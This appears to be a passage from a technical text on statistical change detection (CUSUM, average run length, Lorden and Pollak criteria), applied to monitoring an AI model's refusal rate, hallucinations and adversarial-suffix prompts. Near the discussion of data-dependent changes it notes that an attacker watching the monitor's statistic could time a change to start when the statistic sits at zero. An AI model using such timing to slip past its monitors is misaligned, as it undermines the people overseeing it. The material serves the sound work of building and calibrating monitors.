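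Simulation takes many runs because run lengths vary widely. In Pollak and Tartakovsky's experiment, the standard deviation of the run lengths was 120, almost as large as the mean of 121. The relative error of the estimate is therefore about one divided by the square root of the number of runs. For an ARL of 100,000, reducing the error to 5% takes 400 runs and 40 million scores, which is a small job for a computer. Reducing it to 1% takes a billion scores.

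Simulation can also reproduce daily cycles and dependence between scores if the operator replays long stretches of traffic instead of drawing scores one at a time. This requires much more stored data, since one run at the target ARL covers ten days.

### Increments that are not log-likelihood ratios

Many monitors add up something simpler than a log-likelihood ratio, such as z − k on a score that isn't normally distributed, or the raw output of a classifier. The bound ARL ≥ e^b then doesn't apply directly, because the exponential of the increment may not average 1 in normal traffic.

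A change of scale repairs it. The tilt exponent ω is the positive number for which

E_∞[exp(ω × increment)] = 1

For a log-likelihood ratio, ω = 1 because the likelihood ratio averages 1 in normal traffic. For other increments, a positive ω exists if the increment is negative on average in normal traffic, is sometimes positive, and doesn't have too heavy an upper tail.

To see why this number matters, take the density f₀ of the increment in normal traffic and multiply it by e^(ωz) at each value z. By the definition of ω, the result still integrates to 1, so it is a proper probability distribution, f₁. It gives more weight to large increments than f₀ does, which is why statisticians call it "tilted". The ratio f₁/f₀ is e^(ωz), and its logarithm is ωz. Multiplying every increment by ω thus turns it into a log-likelihood ratio for a change from f₀ to f₁. CUSUM with the original increments and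 threshold b raises its alarms at exactly the same moments as CUSUM with the rescaled increments and threshold ωb, so the earlier proof gives

ARL ≥ e^(ωb)

Pollak and Tartakovsky show that the ARL does grow at this rate. For large b, it is approximately e^(ωb) divided by a constant between 0 and 1.

For z − k with a normal score, the equation gives ω = 2k, which appears in Siegmund's exponent. This value explains why the CUSUM detector in Menelaus has such a short ARL. With a slack of 0.005, ω is only 0.01. At a threshold of h = 5, e^(ωh) is then 1.05, so the threshold is still too low for the ARL to start growing exponentially.

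Two scores can have the same mean and standard deviation but different tilt exponents. Suppose one score is normal and another, perhaps a response time, follows an exponential distribution, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With k = 0.5, ω is 1 for the normal score and 0.583 for the exponential one, whose long upper tail produces large increments more often. At a threshold of 5, the ARLs are about 930 and 186 observations. At 9.65, the normal score has an ARL of 100,000, but the exponential score has an ARL of only about 3,000. With 10,000 observations a day, the first monitor gives a false alarm every ten days on average and the second every seven hours. The gap widens as the threshold rises because ω is in the exponent. Standardising the scores and using one threshold for all of them therefore does not equalise their false alarm rates.

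The refusal marker has the same problem. An operator who treats it as normally distributed would use k = 0.0714, half the shift in standard deviations, and Siegmund's formula would give h = 47.4 for an ARL of 100,000. But refusals are rare and each one makes the CUSUM jump sharply, so ω is 0.110 instead of the 0.143 it would be for normal data. The true ARL is about 29,000 requests, so false alarms come about every three days instead of every ten.

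An operator can estimate ω from a calibration set by trying values until exp(ω × increment) averages 1 over the data. If the estimate is right, setting b = ln(ARL)/ω gives an ARL at least as long as the target. The estimate may be wrong because large increments dominate the average and a calibration set may contain few of them. The operator can also find the threshold by simulation. The logarithm of the ARL rises with the threshold in almost a straight line with slope ω, so the operator can simulate at a few low thresholds, where runs are short, and extend the line to the target, which takes less computation than simulating at the target itself.

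For some scores, no ω exists. If the increment averages zero or more in normal traffic, W drifts up to any threshold without a change, and the ARL grows roughly in proportion to b or b² instead of exponentially. A larger slack fixes this. The upper tail can also be so heavy that the average of exp(ω × increment) is infinite for every positive ω, as with response times that occasionally run a thousand times longer than usual. A single extreme value can then trigger the alarm at almost any threshold. Capping each increment at a fixed maximum solves this, because ω exists for any bounded increment that has a negative average and is sometimes positive.

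## How quickly a change can be detected: Lorden's criterion and its bound

The threshold that gives the operator's chosen ARL also affects how long the monitor takes to detect a real change. This delay varies with when the change happens and the statistic's value at that moment. Statisticians therefore had to choose which delay to measure before they could ask how fast a monitor could be.

### The worst change time and the worst history

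Page measured detection speed by the average delay when the change occurs at the first observation. A rule can do well on this measure and badly in practice. For example, a monitor with a very low threshold in its first hour and a very high one afterwards would catch an immediate change quickly but a later one only after weeks. Bartroff and Tartakovsky point out that, for a given ARL, no single rule has the shortest delay for every change time.

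Gary Lorden, a statistician at Caltech, proposed judging a rule by its worst case. The problem in Lorden (1971), *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, is to find the alarm time T that minimises

J_L(T) = sup_ν ess sup E_ν[(T − ν)⁺ | X_1, …, X_ν]

among all rules whose ARL, E_∞[T], is at least the operator's target.

In the formula, ν is the index of the last normal observation. The positive part (T − ν)⁺ is the delay if the alarm comes after the change and zero otherwise. Without it, a false alarm long before the change would count as a large negative delay and lower the average. The expectation E_ν averages the delay over the data after the change, with the earlier data X_1, …, X_ν held fixed. The essential supremum, "ess sup", takes the largest value of this average over all possible histories, ignoring those of probability zero, and the supremum over ν then takes the worst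 case over change times. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, calls the result the "worst-worst-case" delay.

A running sum S that never resets has an infinite worst-case delay, because S sinks lower the longer the system runs normally before the change. For the rule that alarms at eight refusals in a batch of 100, the worst case is a change about 30 requests into a batch that has had no refusals so far. The delay is then 2,160 requests on average.

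For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the statistic at zero. Suppose two copies of the monitor receive the same data after the change, one starting at W = 0 and the other at W = 3. Each increment moves both copies by the same amount, and a reset at zero can only narrow the gap between them. The copy that started at 3 therefore never falls below the other, so it alarms no later than the other. A new monitor also starts at zero, so CUSUM's worst-case delay equals its average delay for a change at the first observation, which is Page's original measure.

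This makes the delay easy to compute. The operator can reuse the Markov chain equations for the ARL with the refusal rate changed from 2% to 4%:

ℓ_i = 1 + 0.04 ℓ_{i+34} + 0.96 ℓ_{i−1}

The threshold of 312 steps gives an ARL of about 101,000 requests and an ℓ_0 of about 690 requests, or 1.7 hours. In that time the assistant refuses about 28 requests, 14 more than usual. The batch rule has a similar ARL and takes three times as long.

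For CUSUM, the worst history delays detection only slightly longer than a typical one. In normal traffic W is at zero nearly a third of the time and averages about 0.8, so a change at a random moment takes about 50 fewer requests to detect than in the worst case.

### Why the delay is about ln(ARL)/D

No rule can combine a long ARL with an arbitrarily short delay. Suppose that a rule usually raises an alarm within m observations of a change, whatever came before. Over those m observations, the log-likelihood ratios add up to about D × m, so the data are about e^(Dm) times as probable after a change as in normal traffic. Normal traffic must therefore produce similar data, and with them a false alarm, in a block of m observations with a probability of roughly e^(−Dm). The first such block arrives after about e^(Dm) blocks on average, which limits the ARL to roughly

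ARL ≈ m × e^(Dm)

Taking logarithms gives ln(ARL) ≈ Dm + ln m. As the ARL grows, ln m becomes negligible beside Dm, which leaves

delay ≥ ln(ARL)/D × (1 + o(1))

where o(1) stands for a term that shrinks to zero as the ARL goes to infinity. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* describes the bound in terms of evidence: a false-alarm budget requires ln(ARL) nats before the monitor may stop, and each post-change observation supplies D of them.

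Lorden proved this bound and showed that CUSUM attains it. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, the proof treats CUSUM as a set of simple tests, with a new one starting at every observation. Each test sums log-likelihood ratios from its starting point without resetting and raises an alarm if the sum reaches b. In normal traffic, each test has a probability of at most e^(−b) of ever raising an alarm, so the ARL of the full set is again at least e^b. After a change, the set raises an alarm at least as soon as a single test started at the change, which needs about b/D observations. Setting b = ln(ARL) therefore meets the false-alarm target, and the delay matches the lower bound as the ARL grows.

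For the assistant, an ARL of 100,000 requests requires 11.5 nats, which take about 11.5/0.0079 = 1,450 requests, or 3.5 hours, to accumulate. A tenfold increase in the ARL adds ln 10 = 2.3 nats, which take about 290 more requests, or 42 minutes. Under the batch rule, raising the threshold from eight refusals to ten made false alarms 27 times rarer but added 12,500 requests to the delay.

But CUSUM with the exact threshold needs only 690 requests, less than half of the bound. The bound holds only in the limit of large ARL, and 100,000 is not large enough when each request carries so little evidence. The derivation dropped the term ln m, which is about 6.5 here, more than half of the 11.5 nats. Keeping that term and solving ARL = m × e^(Dm) gives about 640 requests, close to the actual 690.

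For larger ARLs, the formula stays about 760 requests too high. At one false alarm a year, it gives a delay of 1,900 requests, while the true delay is about 1,140. The formula therefore accurately predicts the added delay from making false alarms rarer, but overestimates the total delay. It also gives a fair estimate of the total if the operator sets the threshold using the simple bound ARL ≥ e^b, because CUSUM with b = 11.5 has a delay of about 1,360 requests.

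### How the delay depends on the size of the shift

When a normally distributed score shifts by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. Halving the shift divides the evidence per observation by four, so the formula ln(ARL)/D gives a delay four times as long. The table compares this formula with the delay of a one-sided CUSUM whose ARL is 100,000 observations. The delays in the last column come from Siegmund's approximation with the direction of the drift reversed:

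delay ≈ (e^(−2k(h + 1.166)) + 2k(h + 1.166) − 1) / (2k²)

| Shift δ (standard deviations) | D (nats per observation) | ln(ARL)/D | CUSUM's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 23 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 92 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 368 | 226 |
| 0.125 | 0.0078 | 1,474 | 726 |

The formula overestimates the delay slightly for a large shift and by a factor of two for the smallest. At this ARL, halving the shift actually multiplies the delay by 3.2 to 3.4. In the last row, each observation provides about as much evidence as a request to the assistant, and the delay is also similar.

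An informative score can make up for a small sample. Suppose the judge model grades only 500 responses a day, and its two-sided monitor has an ARL of 5,000 grades, or ten days. If the mean grade falls by one point, or half a standard deviation, each grade gives 0.125 nats of information about the fall, 16 times as much as a request gives about the refusal rate. If the grades are normally distributed, CUSUM detects the fall after about 49 grades, or 2.4 hours. The refusal monitor takes 1.7 hours but has to score 20 times as many responses.

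The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of D. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates D at 3.5 nats per token, which is as much information as 440 requests give about the assistant's refusal rate. This puts the minimum delay at little more than one token, but CUSUM with Gaussian increments took 41 tokens. Part of the gap may come from the estimate, which treats the 33 features of each token as independent. If several features carry the same information, the estimate counts it more than once and makes D too large. CUSUM is also slower when its increments don't fit the real change.

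Uncertainty about the baseline also reduces the evidence each request provides. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove a lower bound on detection delay for monitors that must meet their ARL requirement for every baseline in a family. In their bound, D is the smallest KL divergence from the post-change distribution to any of those baselines. If the assistant's normal refusal rate could be anything up to 2.5%, D is the divergence from a 4% rate to a 2.5% rate, which is only 0.0039 nats per request. The first-order delay then doubles to about 2,900 requests.

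### CUSUM is exactly optimal, under strict assumptions

Lorden's theorem left open whether another rule could beat CUSUM at a finite ARL. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that if the threshold gives CUSUM exactly the required ARL, no rule with at least that ARL has a shorter worst-case delay in Lorden's sense. For the assistant, this means that no rule with at least the same ARL can have a worst-case delay below 690 requests.

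Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. Ritov constructed a random mechanism for choosing the change time, in which the chance of a change at each moment depends on the data so far. CUSUM is the best possible response to this mechanism.

Both proofs assume that the change is abrupt and permanent, that the observations are i.i.d. before the change and i.i.d. after it, and that the operator knows both distributions exactly. For dependent data, Tze Leung Lai proved in 1998 that CUSUM still attains the bound to first order under certain conditions, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of Lai's work. CUSUM must then use the probability of each observation given all the earlier ones.

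Xie and colleagues mention that the exactly optimal procedure is a slightly modified CUSUM, which resets a negative value to zero before adding the new increment instead of after. With a positive threshold, the two versions raise every alarm at the same time, so the difference matters only for extremely short ARLs.

### Pollak's criterion

Lorden's criterion assumes the least favourable data before the change, which many statisticians consider too pessimistic. In 1985, Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, proposed averaging over that history instead:

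J_P(T) = sup_ν E_ν[T − ν | T > ν]

Pollak's criterion is the average delay for the worst change time, given that the monitor has not raised a false alarm before the change. It never exceeds Lorden's delay. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky prefer it for practical purposes because Lorden's criterion takes the worst case twice, over the change time and over the observations before the change.

For CUSUM, the two criteria give the same number because the statistic is always zero when a change occurs at the very start. Lai proved that the first-order lower bound, ln(ARL)/D, also applies to Pollak's criterion. The choice of criterion matters when two rules both attain that bound but their delays differ by a smaller amount. First-order optimality requires only that the ratio of a rule's delay to the best possible delay approach 1, which allows a gap of hundreds of requests.

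Pollak's own rule modifies the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which starts its statistic R at zero. In that procedure, the average delay depends on the change time at first, then levels off as the distribution of R settles. Pollak's rule draws the starting value of R at random from the settled distribution, which makes the average delay the same for all change times. As the ARL grows, the difference between this delay and the smallest possible one shrinks to zero.

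Neither criterion quite fits a monitor that has run for months, restarting after each false alarm, before anything goes wrong. For that case, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky use the average delay between a change in the distant future and the first alarm after it. The ordinary Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, restarted from zero each time, minimises this delay exactly. Consistent with this result, numerical comparisons cited by Bartroff and Tartakovsky show that CUSUM is faster when the change comes early and Shiryaev-Roberts is faster when it comes late.

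Pollak's problem at a finite ARL had no general solution until Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, proved that an optimal rule exists for every ARL above 1 and characterised its delay exactly. The theorem covers all rules, including those that use the whole history or make random choices, but it still assumes independent observations and known distributions.

The proof turns the problem round. It fixes a maximum delay r and asks for the largest ARL that any rule can achieve while keeping the average delay at or below r for every change time. Tajer describes each rule by the probability that it is still running after each possible history. In terms of these probabilities, the ARL and all the delay limits become linear, so the question becomes a linear program with infinitely many variables. The smallest r that supports the required ARL is the optimal delay. Cutting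 the program off after N observations gives rules that a computer can find, and their delays approach the optimum as N grows. These rules update a statistic much like R:

M_n = ω_n + likelihood ratio × M_{n−1}

The added weight ω_n and the threshold may both change over time. If they stay constant, the recursion reduces to Shiryaev-Roberts.

The practical gain so far is small. For a normal score and an ARL of 10 observations, Tajer's computed rules improve on the best Shiryaev-Roberts variant by at most about 2%. A horizon of N observations needs N weights and must be at least as long as the ARL, so the assistant's monitor would need at least 100,000 weights. Tajer also gives an exact formula for yes-no scores, but only for ARLs up to one divided by the baseline rate, which is 50 requests for the assistant. At that limit, the optimal rule raises an alarm at every refusal, about 200 times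 a day in normal traffic.

### When the change depends on the data

Moustakides (2008) argues in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited* that Lorden's and Pollak's criteria describe different situations. The charge that Lorden's criterion is pessimistic assumes that they describe the same one. In the paper's model, the distribution may switch before each new observation with some probability. Lorden's criterion is the worst case when that probability can depend in any way on the data so far, and Pollak's is the worst case when the change time is unknown but unrelated to the data.

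Pollak's criterion therefore suits changes whose timing doesn't depend on the monitored scores, such as those caused by a server failure or news of a chemical accident. Lorden's is better when someone can watch the system and choose when the change happens, whether that is an attacker or a team that waits for the refusal rate to settle before releasing an update. An attacker who could see the assistant's CUSUM statistic would start when it was at zero. With an ARL of 100,000, detection would then take only about 50 requests longer than if the attacker had started at a random time.

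Sometimes the operator knows when changes are possible, for instance if the model can change only at a logged release. Moustakides extends Lorden's criterion to changes that can occur only at observed moments and derives the optimal rule for a shift in the drift of Brownian motion. A rule that uses this knowledge might detect a change faster than ordinary CUSUM, which treats every observation as a possible change time.

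The distinction also affects how to test a monitor. A typical simulation inserts the change at a fixed or random position, regardless of the data before it. Moustakides warns that this assumes the narrower model and favours rules designed for it. To measure Lorden's delay for CUSUM, the simulation should start the change when the statistic is at zero.

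## What the average run length hides: early alarms, short streams and many monitors

Alarm rules with the same ARL can spread their false alarms over time in very different ways. The spread matters when a team has just switched on a monitor, when a stream ends after a hundred observations, and when someone runs many monitors at once.

### When false alarms arrive

A team that sets an ARL of ten days might expect about ten quiet days. But the chance of a false alarm on the first day is 9.5%, and the chance of one within ten days is 63%. Half of all runs end within seven days, while 5% last longer than thirty. These figures come from the exponential distribution, which CUSUM run lengths follow closely:

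P(T ≤ t) ≈ 1 − e^(−t/ARL)

The wait for a false alarm is roughly exponential because CUSUM keeps restarting from zero. In the assistant's normal traffic, a refusal lifts W off zero about 60 times a day. About one in 600 of these climbs reaches the threshold for a ten-day ARL, and the rest fall back to zero. Each climb is a new attempt with the same small chance of reaching the threshold.

Pollak and Tartakovsky prove that the distribution approaches an exponential as the threshold grows. In their simulations, the fit was already very good at an ARL of about 120 observations, and they note that ARLs in practice usually start at around 300.

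When the wait for a false alarm is exponential, the chance of one doesn't depend on how long the monitor has been quiet. With a ten-day ARL, the chance of a false alarm on the tenth day is still 9.5% after nine quiet days. About 16% of weeks contain two or more false alarms by chance. A thirty-day trial produces three on average, but it produces none 5% of the time and six or more 8% of the time. Counting alarms for a month is therefore a poor way to check whether a threshold gives the intended ARL.

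The check works better with many parallel streams. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applies a change detector to the blood potassium of heart attack patients. At an ARL of 180 measurements, the exponential formula predicts that 28% of patients whose levels never change will trigger an alarm within the first 60 measurements. Among patients who survived, 39% did. At a higher threshold, with an ARL of about 1,200, the formula predicts 5%, but the actual figure was 23%. The paper concludes that survivors' potassium levels change too, though less than those of patients who die. A wrong model of normal potassium would produce the same excess, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the alarm counts.

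### Mei's objection

In a 2008 article, the statistician Yajun Mei asked whether the ARL is always an informative criterion. *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* (Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre, 2019) describes examples from Mei's article in which the ARL is infinite although the detection delay is finite. In these examples, the distribution before the change is itself chosen at random from several.

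In a milder version, a company runs many assistants, half with a normal refusal rate of 2% and half with 1%, and gives them all the same CUSUM. The threshold that gives a ten-day ARL at 2% gives an ARL of about 250 years at 1%. The ARL for an assistant picked at random is therefore about 125 years, even though half the assistants raise a false alarm every ten days on average.

A large mean can also hide early alarms when there is only one baseline. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives a lottery as a counterexample. A coin is tossed at the start, and the alarm is raised at the first observation on heads or at the seventh on tails. The ARL is (1 + 7)/2 = 4, but half of all runs end at the first observation. Similarly, if the assistant's monitor alarmed at request 1 on heads and at request 199,999 on tails, it would have an ARL of exactly 100,000 requests without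 using any data on refusals.

Nobody would deploy the lottery, but some real designs deliberately shift false alarms towards the start. Ramdas gives the example of a Shewhart chart for a normally distributed score with an ARL of 100 observations. A constant threshold gives a 1% chance of a false alarm at each observation. The alternative chart allows 10% at the first observation and 0.9% at each later one, which leaves the ARL at 100. If the score has already shifted by one standard deviation when monitoring begins, this chart has a 39% chance of raising an alarm at the first observation, compared with 9% for the constant threshold. However, its worst-case delay, by Lorden's definition, is 11.5 observations rather than 10.8. This trade-off could be worthwhile just after a new model version goes live, when faults are most likely, but an operator can't detect it from the ARL alone.

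*Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"* (2008), one of the published replies to Mei's article, sides with Mei and argues that operators need limits on false alarms within each stretch of time. The main defence of the ARL is that if run lengths are exponentially distributed, their mean determines every other probability, which is why Pollak and Tartakovsky call the ARL "an exhaustive performance metric".

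That defence holds for CUSUM on independent observations with one known baseline. Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky (2015), in *Asymptotically optimal pointwise and minimax quickest change-point detection for dependent data*, accept it in that case but not in general. When data are dependent, run lengths need not be close to exponentially distributed, and a large ARL no longer guarantees a small chance of a false alarm in a given period. Mei's objection therefore has more force for the assistant's monitor on real traffic than under the textbook assumptions, where it has little.

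### Limits on the probability of a false alarm

The strictest alternative to an ARL is a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, say 5% over the whole life of the monitor. CUSUM with a fixed threshold can't meet this limit, because it will eventually raise a false alarm. The evidence required for an alarm must therefore grow with time. One way to do this is to start a new test at every request and give the test that starts at request k a false alarm probability of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), so that the probabilities add up to 5%. After a year of the assistant's traffic, a new test needs 33 nats of evidence, or about 4,200 requests, to detect the doubled refusal rate. For a monitor that runs indefinitely, this growing delay is a serious drawback, and few operators need so strict a guarantee.

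A limit within a window is more practical. The operator chooses a window of m observations and requires that, if the monitor has been silent so far, the chance of a false alarm in the next m observations is at most α. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, prove that this requirement is stronger than an ARL and give the conversion:

ARL ≥ 1 + m(1 − α)/α

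If the assistant's chance of a false alarm is at most 9.5% on every day, its ARL is at least about 95,000 requests. But a high ARL doesn't guarantee a low chance of a false alarm every day. A rule that gives no alarms for 100,000 requests and then alarms at almost every request has the required ARL, but from the eleventh day it is nearly certain to give a false alarm.

Without the condition "if the monitor has been silent so far", the probability of a first alarm on day 200 is tiny for almost any rule, because most runs have ended long before then. Sokolov and colleagues show that a rule can keep this unconditional probability low and still become almost certain to raise an alarm once it has run long enough without one.

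*An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) calls the window probability a "more exhaustive" measure than the ARL and notes that the same numerical methods can compute both. For the refusal marker, the operator uses the same Markov chain but tracks the probability of each level from one request to the next. The chance of an alarm within m requests is the total probability that has crossed the threshold by then.

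Kuhn and colleagues simplify the criterion further. If run lengths are nearly exponential, the chance of a false alarm is about the same in every window of a given length, so it is enough to limit the chance of a false alarm before some time N. Suppose a team watches each new release for a week, or 70,000 requests, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in that time. The exponential formula gives an ARL of 70,000/−ln(0.95), about 1.4 million requests. The threshold rises from 6.2 to 8.8, which delays detection of the doubled refusal rate by about 47 minutes.

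Some monitors instead run a significance test at every step and alarm at the first p-value below α. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that their ARL is at least 1/(2α) + 1/2, which is about half the 1/α one might expect. For example, suppose a rule picks one of the first 100,000 requests at random and alarms there. Each of those requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the alarm, but the ARL is only 50,000.5. A guarantee of 1/α requires each p-value to be valid given everything that came before. This rule doesn't meet that condition, because an alarm at the next request becomes more likely the longer the rule goes without one.

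### A constant alarm probability at every step

Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2022), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, design detectors to have a constant chance of a false alarm at each step. The detectors compare a sliding window of recent data with a reference set, and can handle data whose distribution is unknown, such as text or images. With a fixed threshold, the first full window has the intended false alarm probability α. The next window shares all but one of its observations with the first, so if the first didn't trigger an alarm, the second probably won't either, and its false alarm probability is some unknown number below α. The actual ARL is therefore often orders of magnitude longer than the operator asked for, and detection is needlessly slow.

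Cobb and colleagues address this by letting the threshold vary over time. They simulate many streams from the reference data and set the first threshold so that a fraction α of the streams exceed it. They then drop those streams, set the second threshold so that a fraction α of the remaining streams exceed it, and so on. Once the windows no longer overlap with the first one, the threshold can stay constant. With these thresholds, the run length follows a geometric distribution, the discrete version of the exponential, with mean 1/α. Cobb and colleagues credit the idea to work from 2008, which assumed that the operator could draw fresh normal data at will. They adapted it to work with a finite reference set, as is usual in machine learning, and released it in the Python library alibi-detect.

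CUSUM on the refusal marker gains little from this method because its hazard settles within a few hundred requests, a small fraction of a 100,000-request ARL. The method helps most when the window is long compared with the ARL. It also needs many simulations if α is small. At α = 1/100,000, only one simulated stream in 100,000 exceeds each threshold, so estimating the thresholds well would take millions of streams. E-detectors also protect against early alarms, because their chance of a false alarm within t observations is guaranteed to be at most t/b.

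### Streams that end early

A monitor that looks for hallucinations within a single response may have a stream of only 120 tokens. With a false alarm rate of 1% per token, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean 120-token answer is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%.

The natural quantity to control for short streams is the share of clean streams that trigger an alarm. Limiting it to 1% of 120-token answers requires an ARL of about 12,000 tokens, a hundred times the length of the answer. Even then, an assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day would produce about 100 false alarms daily. Reducing that to one false alarm every ten days would require an ARL of 12 million tokens. Longer answers are also more likely to trigger false alarms. With an ARL of 12,000 tokens, a 500-token answer has a 4% chance of a false alarm, so long answers take up a disproportionate share of the reviewers' time.

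Short streams also make the ARL hard to measure. If a test set contains only 120-token answers, most streams end before any alarm. A common estimate averages the alarm times of only the streams that raised an alarm. In the example with a true ARL of 12,000, those alarms fall almost evenly between token 1 and token 120, so the estimate is about 60.

Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, borrow the Kaplan-Meier estimator from medicine. In a clinical trial, some patients are still alive when the study ends, so we know only that they survived at least that long. The estimator uses these incomplete records instead of discarding them. Each time a death occurs, it computes the fraction of patients still under observation who survive it. The running product of these fractions is the survival curve, and the area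 under the curve is the mean survival time. Miyagawa and Ebihara treat each stream as a patient and the alarm as the death. A stream leaves observation when it ends or when the real change occurs.

Suppose there are three clean streams. One raises an alarm at observation 40, one ends at 60 without an alarm, and one raises an alarm at 100. The common estimate averages 40 and 100, which gives 70. The survival curve is 1 up to 40, then 2/3 until 100, then zero, so the new estimate, the area under this curve, is 40 + 60 × 2/3 = 80. The method estimates detection delay in the same way, counting observations from the change.

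Miyagawa and Ebihara prove that cutting streams short always biases the survival method's ARL estimate downward, but never by more than it biases the common estimate. The error can still be huge because the survival curve stops at the longest stream in the data. For the 120-token answers, the survival method gives about 119 tokens instead of 12,000. If the alarm rate is constant, dividing the total number of clean tokens by the number of alarms works much better. A thousand answers with ten alarms give 120,000/10 = 12,000 tokens. The survival method is better when the alarm rate may vary and some streams are about as long as the runs to be measured.

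It also assumes that a stream's length is unrelated to when the alarm would have come. Chat data can easily break this assumption. If the monitored score is a model's confidence, and the model writes longer answers when its confidence is low, then length and alarm time are linked.

### Tuning the threshold to a benchmark

Some developers of short-stream monitors don't use an ARL. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, apply CUSUM to the tokens of a single prompt. They look for adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker's software appends to a harmful request so that the model will comply. They monitor the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, scaled by how much that entropy typically varies over the system prompt. On training data, they chose the threshold that maximised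 F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks that trigger an alarm). On LLaMA-2-7B, the detector reached an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best detector based on windows of improbable text.

The main experiments use a slack of zero, which would be a bad choice for an endless stream. A slack of −0.5, which pushes W upwards even on harmless text, gave a higher F1 on all six models tested. This can work because W resets to zero at the end of each prompt.

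More importantly, precision depends on how common attacks are, and the benchmark contains equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. If a detector catches every attack and flags 10% of harmless prompts, 91% of its alarms on the benchmark are real. But if only ten of the assistant's 10,000 daily requests are attacks, the same detector raises about 1,000 false alarms a day and only 1% of its alarms are real. A threshold tuned to F1 on balanced data could be far too low for such traffic.

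How much this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also use their detector as a filter that decides which prompts go to LLaMA Guard, a separate safety classifier that takes more compute to run. On mostly harmless traffic, this cut calls to the classifier by 17–22% while preserving its detection quality. A false alarm in this setup leads to only one extra call, so thousands of them are acceptable.

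### How many alarms are real

When engineers investigate every alarm, precision (the share of alarms that are real) matters a great deal. A ten-day ARL gives about 36 false alarms a year. If the assistant also really changes twice a year and the monitor catches both changes, only about 5% of its alarms are real. With so few real alarms, engineers can develop alert fatigue and start dismissing alarms without reading them.

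The table shows how much a longer ARL would increase the detection delay. The delays are for the doubled refusal rate and assume independent requests and a known baseline.

| ARL | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 36.5 | 5% | 690 requests (1.7 hours) |
| 100 days | 3.7 | 35% | 980 requests (2.4 hours) |
| 1 year | 1 | 67% | 1,140 requests (2.7 hours) |
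| 10 years | 0.1 | 95% | 1,430 requests (3.4 hours) |

Raising the ARL from ten days to a year adds about an hour to the delay, but most alarms are then real, whereas nearly all were false before. For most teams, that is worth the extra delay. An alarm budget based on how many false alarms the team can tolerate investigating may therefore allow too many. It is better to estimate the number of real changes and choose an ARL that keeps false alarms below that number. Rarer changes require a longer ARL, but a ten-year ARL is hard to trust because no operator has ten years of normal traffic to test it on.

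The trade-off is less attractive at low traffic. At 100 requests a day, the refusal monitor would need thresholds for ARLs of 1,000 and 36,500 requests, and the threshold for the longer ARL would add several days to the detection delay.

### Fifty monitors

Most operators watch more than one score. Suppose the team runs 50 independent monitors on the assistant's traffic, each with a different score and a ten-day ARL. False alarm rates add, so the team averages five false alarms a day, and the first comes after 4.8 hours on average.

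To return to one false alarm in ten days overall, each of the 50 monitors needs an ARL of 500 days. That increase raises each threshold by ln 50 = 3.9 nats. The refusal monitor takes about 490 requests to accumulate 3.9 nats, so its detection delay grows by 1.2 hours. Going from 50 to 5,000 monitors would add only another 4.6 nats.

Scores computed from the same requests are seldom independent. A burst of unusual prompts might raise the refusal rate, the embedding distance and the response length together. False alarms then come in clusters, but they still average five a day, because averages add whether or not the monitors are independent. Adding ln 50 to each threshold still keeps the average number of false alarms within the budget, but the thresholds may be higher than the team needs if one investigation can deal with a whole cluster.

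### Pooling or splitting the traffic

Dividing the traffic, for example by language, can also produce 50 monitors. If each of 50 languages has 200 requests a day, an ARL of 500 days is 100,000 requests, the same as for the single monitor on all the traffic. So the threshold stays at 6.2, and the whole set still gives one false alarm in ten days. However, evidence now accumulates 50 times more slowly in each monitor.

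Whether that is worthwhile depends on how widely a change spreads. If a faulty update doubles the refusal rate in every language, the pooled monitor detects it in 1.7 hours, while the first of the 50 separate monitors to detect it takes most of a day. If the refusal rate doubles in only one language, the overall rate rises from 2% to 2.04%. The pooled monitor then takes about eight days on average to raise an alarm, barely less than the ten days it takes when nothing has changed. The separate monitor for that language detects the change after its usual 690 requests, or three and a half days.

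The team can run both the pooled monitor and the separate ones, giving each approach half of the allowed false alarms. This doubles each monitor's ARL and adds 0.69 to its threshold, which delays detection by about 13 minutes for the pooled monitor and about 10 hours for each separate one. These delays are modest given that the team can then cover both kinds of change.

A change that affects, say, ten of the 50 languages lies between these cases. Waiting for the largest of the 50 statistics to cross a threshold ignores the evidence from the other nine affected languages, and pooling dilutes the evidence with traffic from the 40 unaffected ones. In 2010 Mei proposed adding up the separate CUSUM statistics and comparing the total with one threshold. Each statistic stays near zero while its language is normal, so the unaffected languages add less noise than they do in the pooled refusal rate.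 Other rules assume that a certain fraction of streams will change, and they work best when that assumption is about right.

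## What happens when the change is not the one expected

CUSUM's increments compare the baseline with one particular change. The assistant's monitor is set to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 4%, and every change so far has been that size. But a real fault might raise the rate to 2.5% or 8%, or lower it, and the operator seldom knows which in advance.

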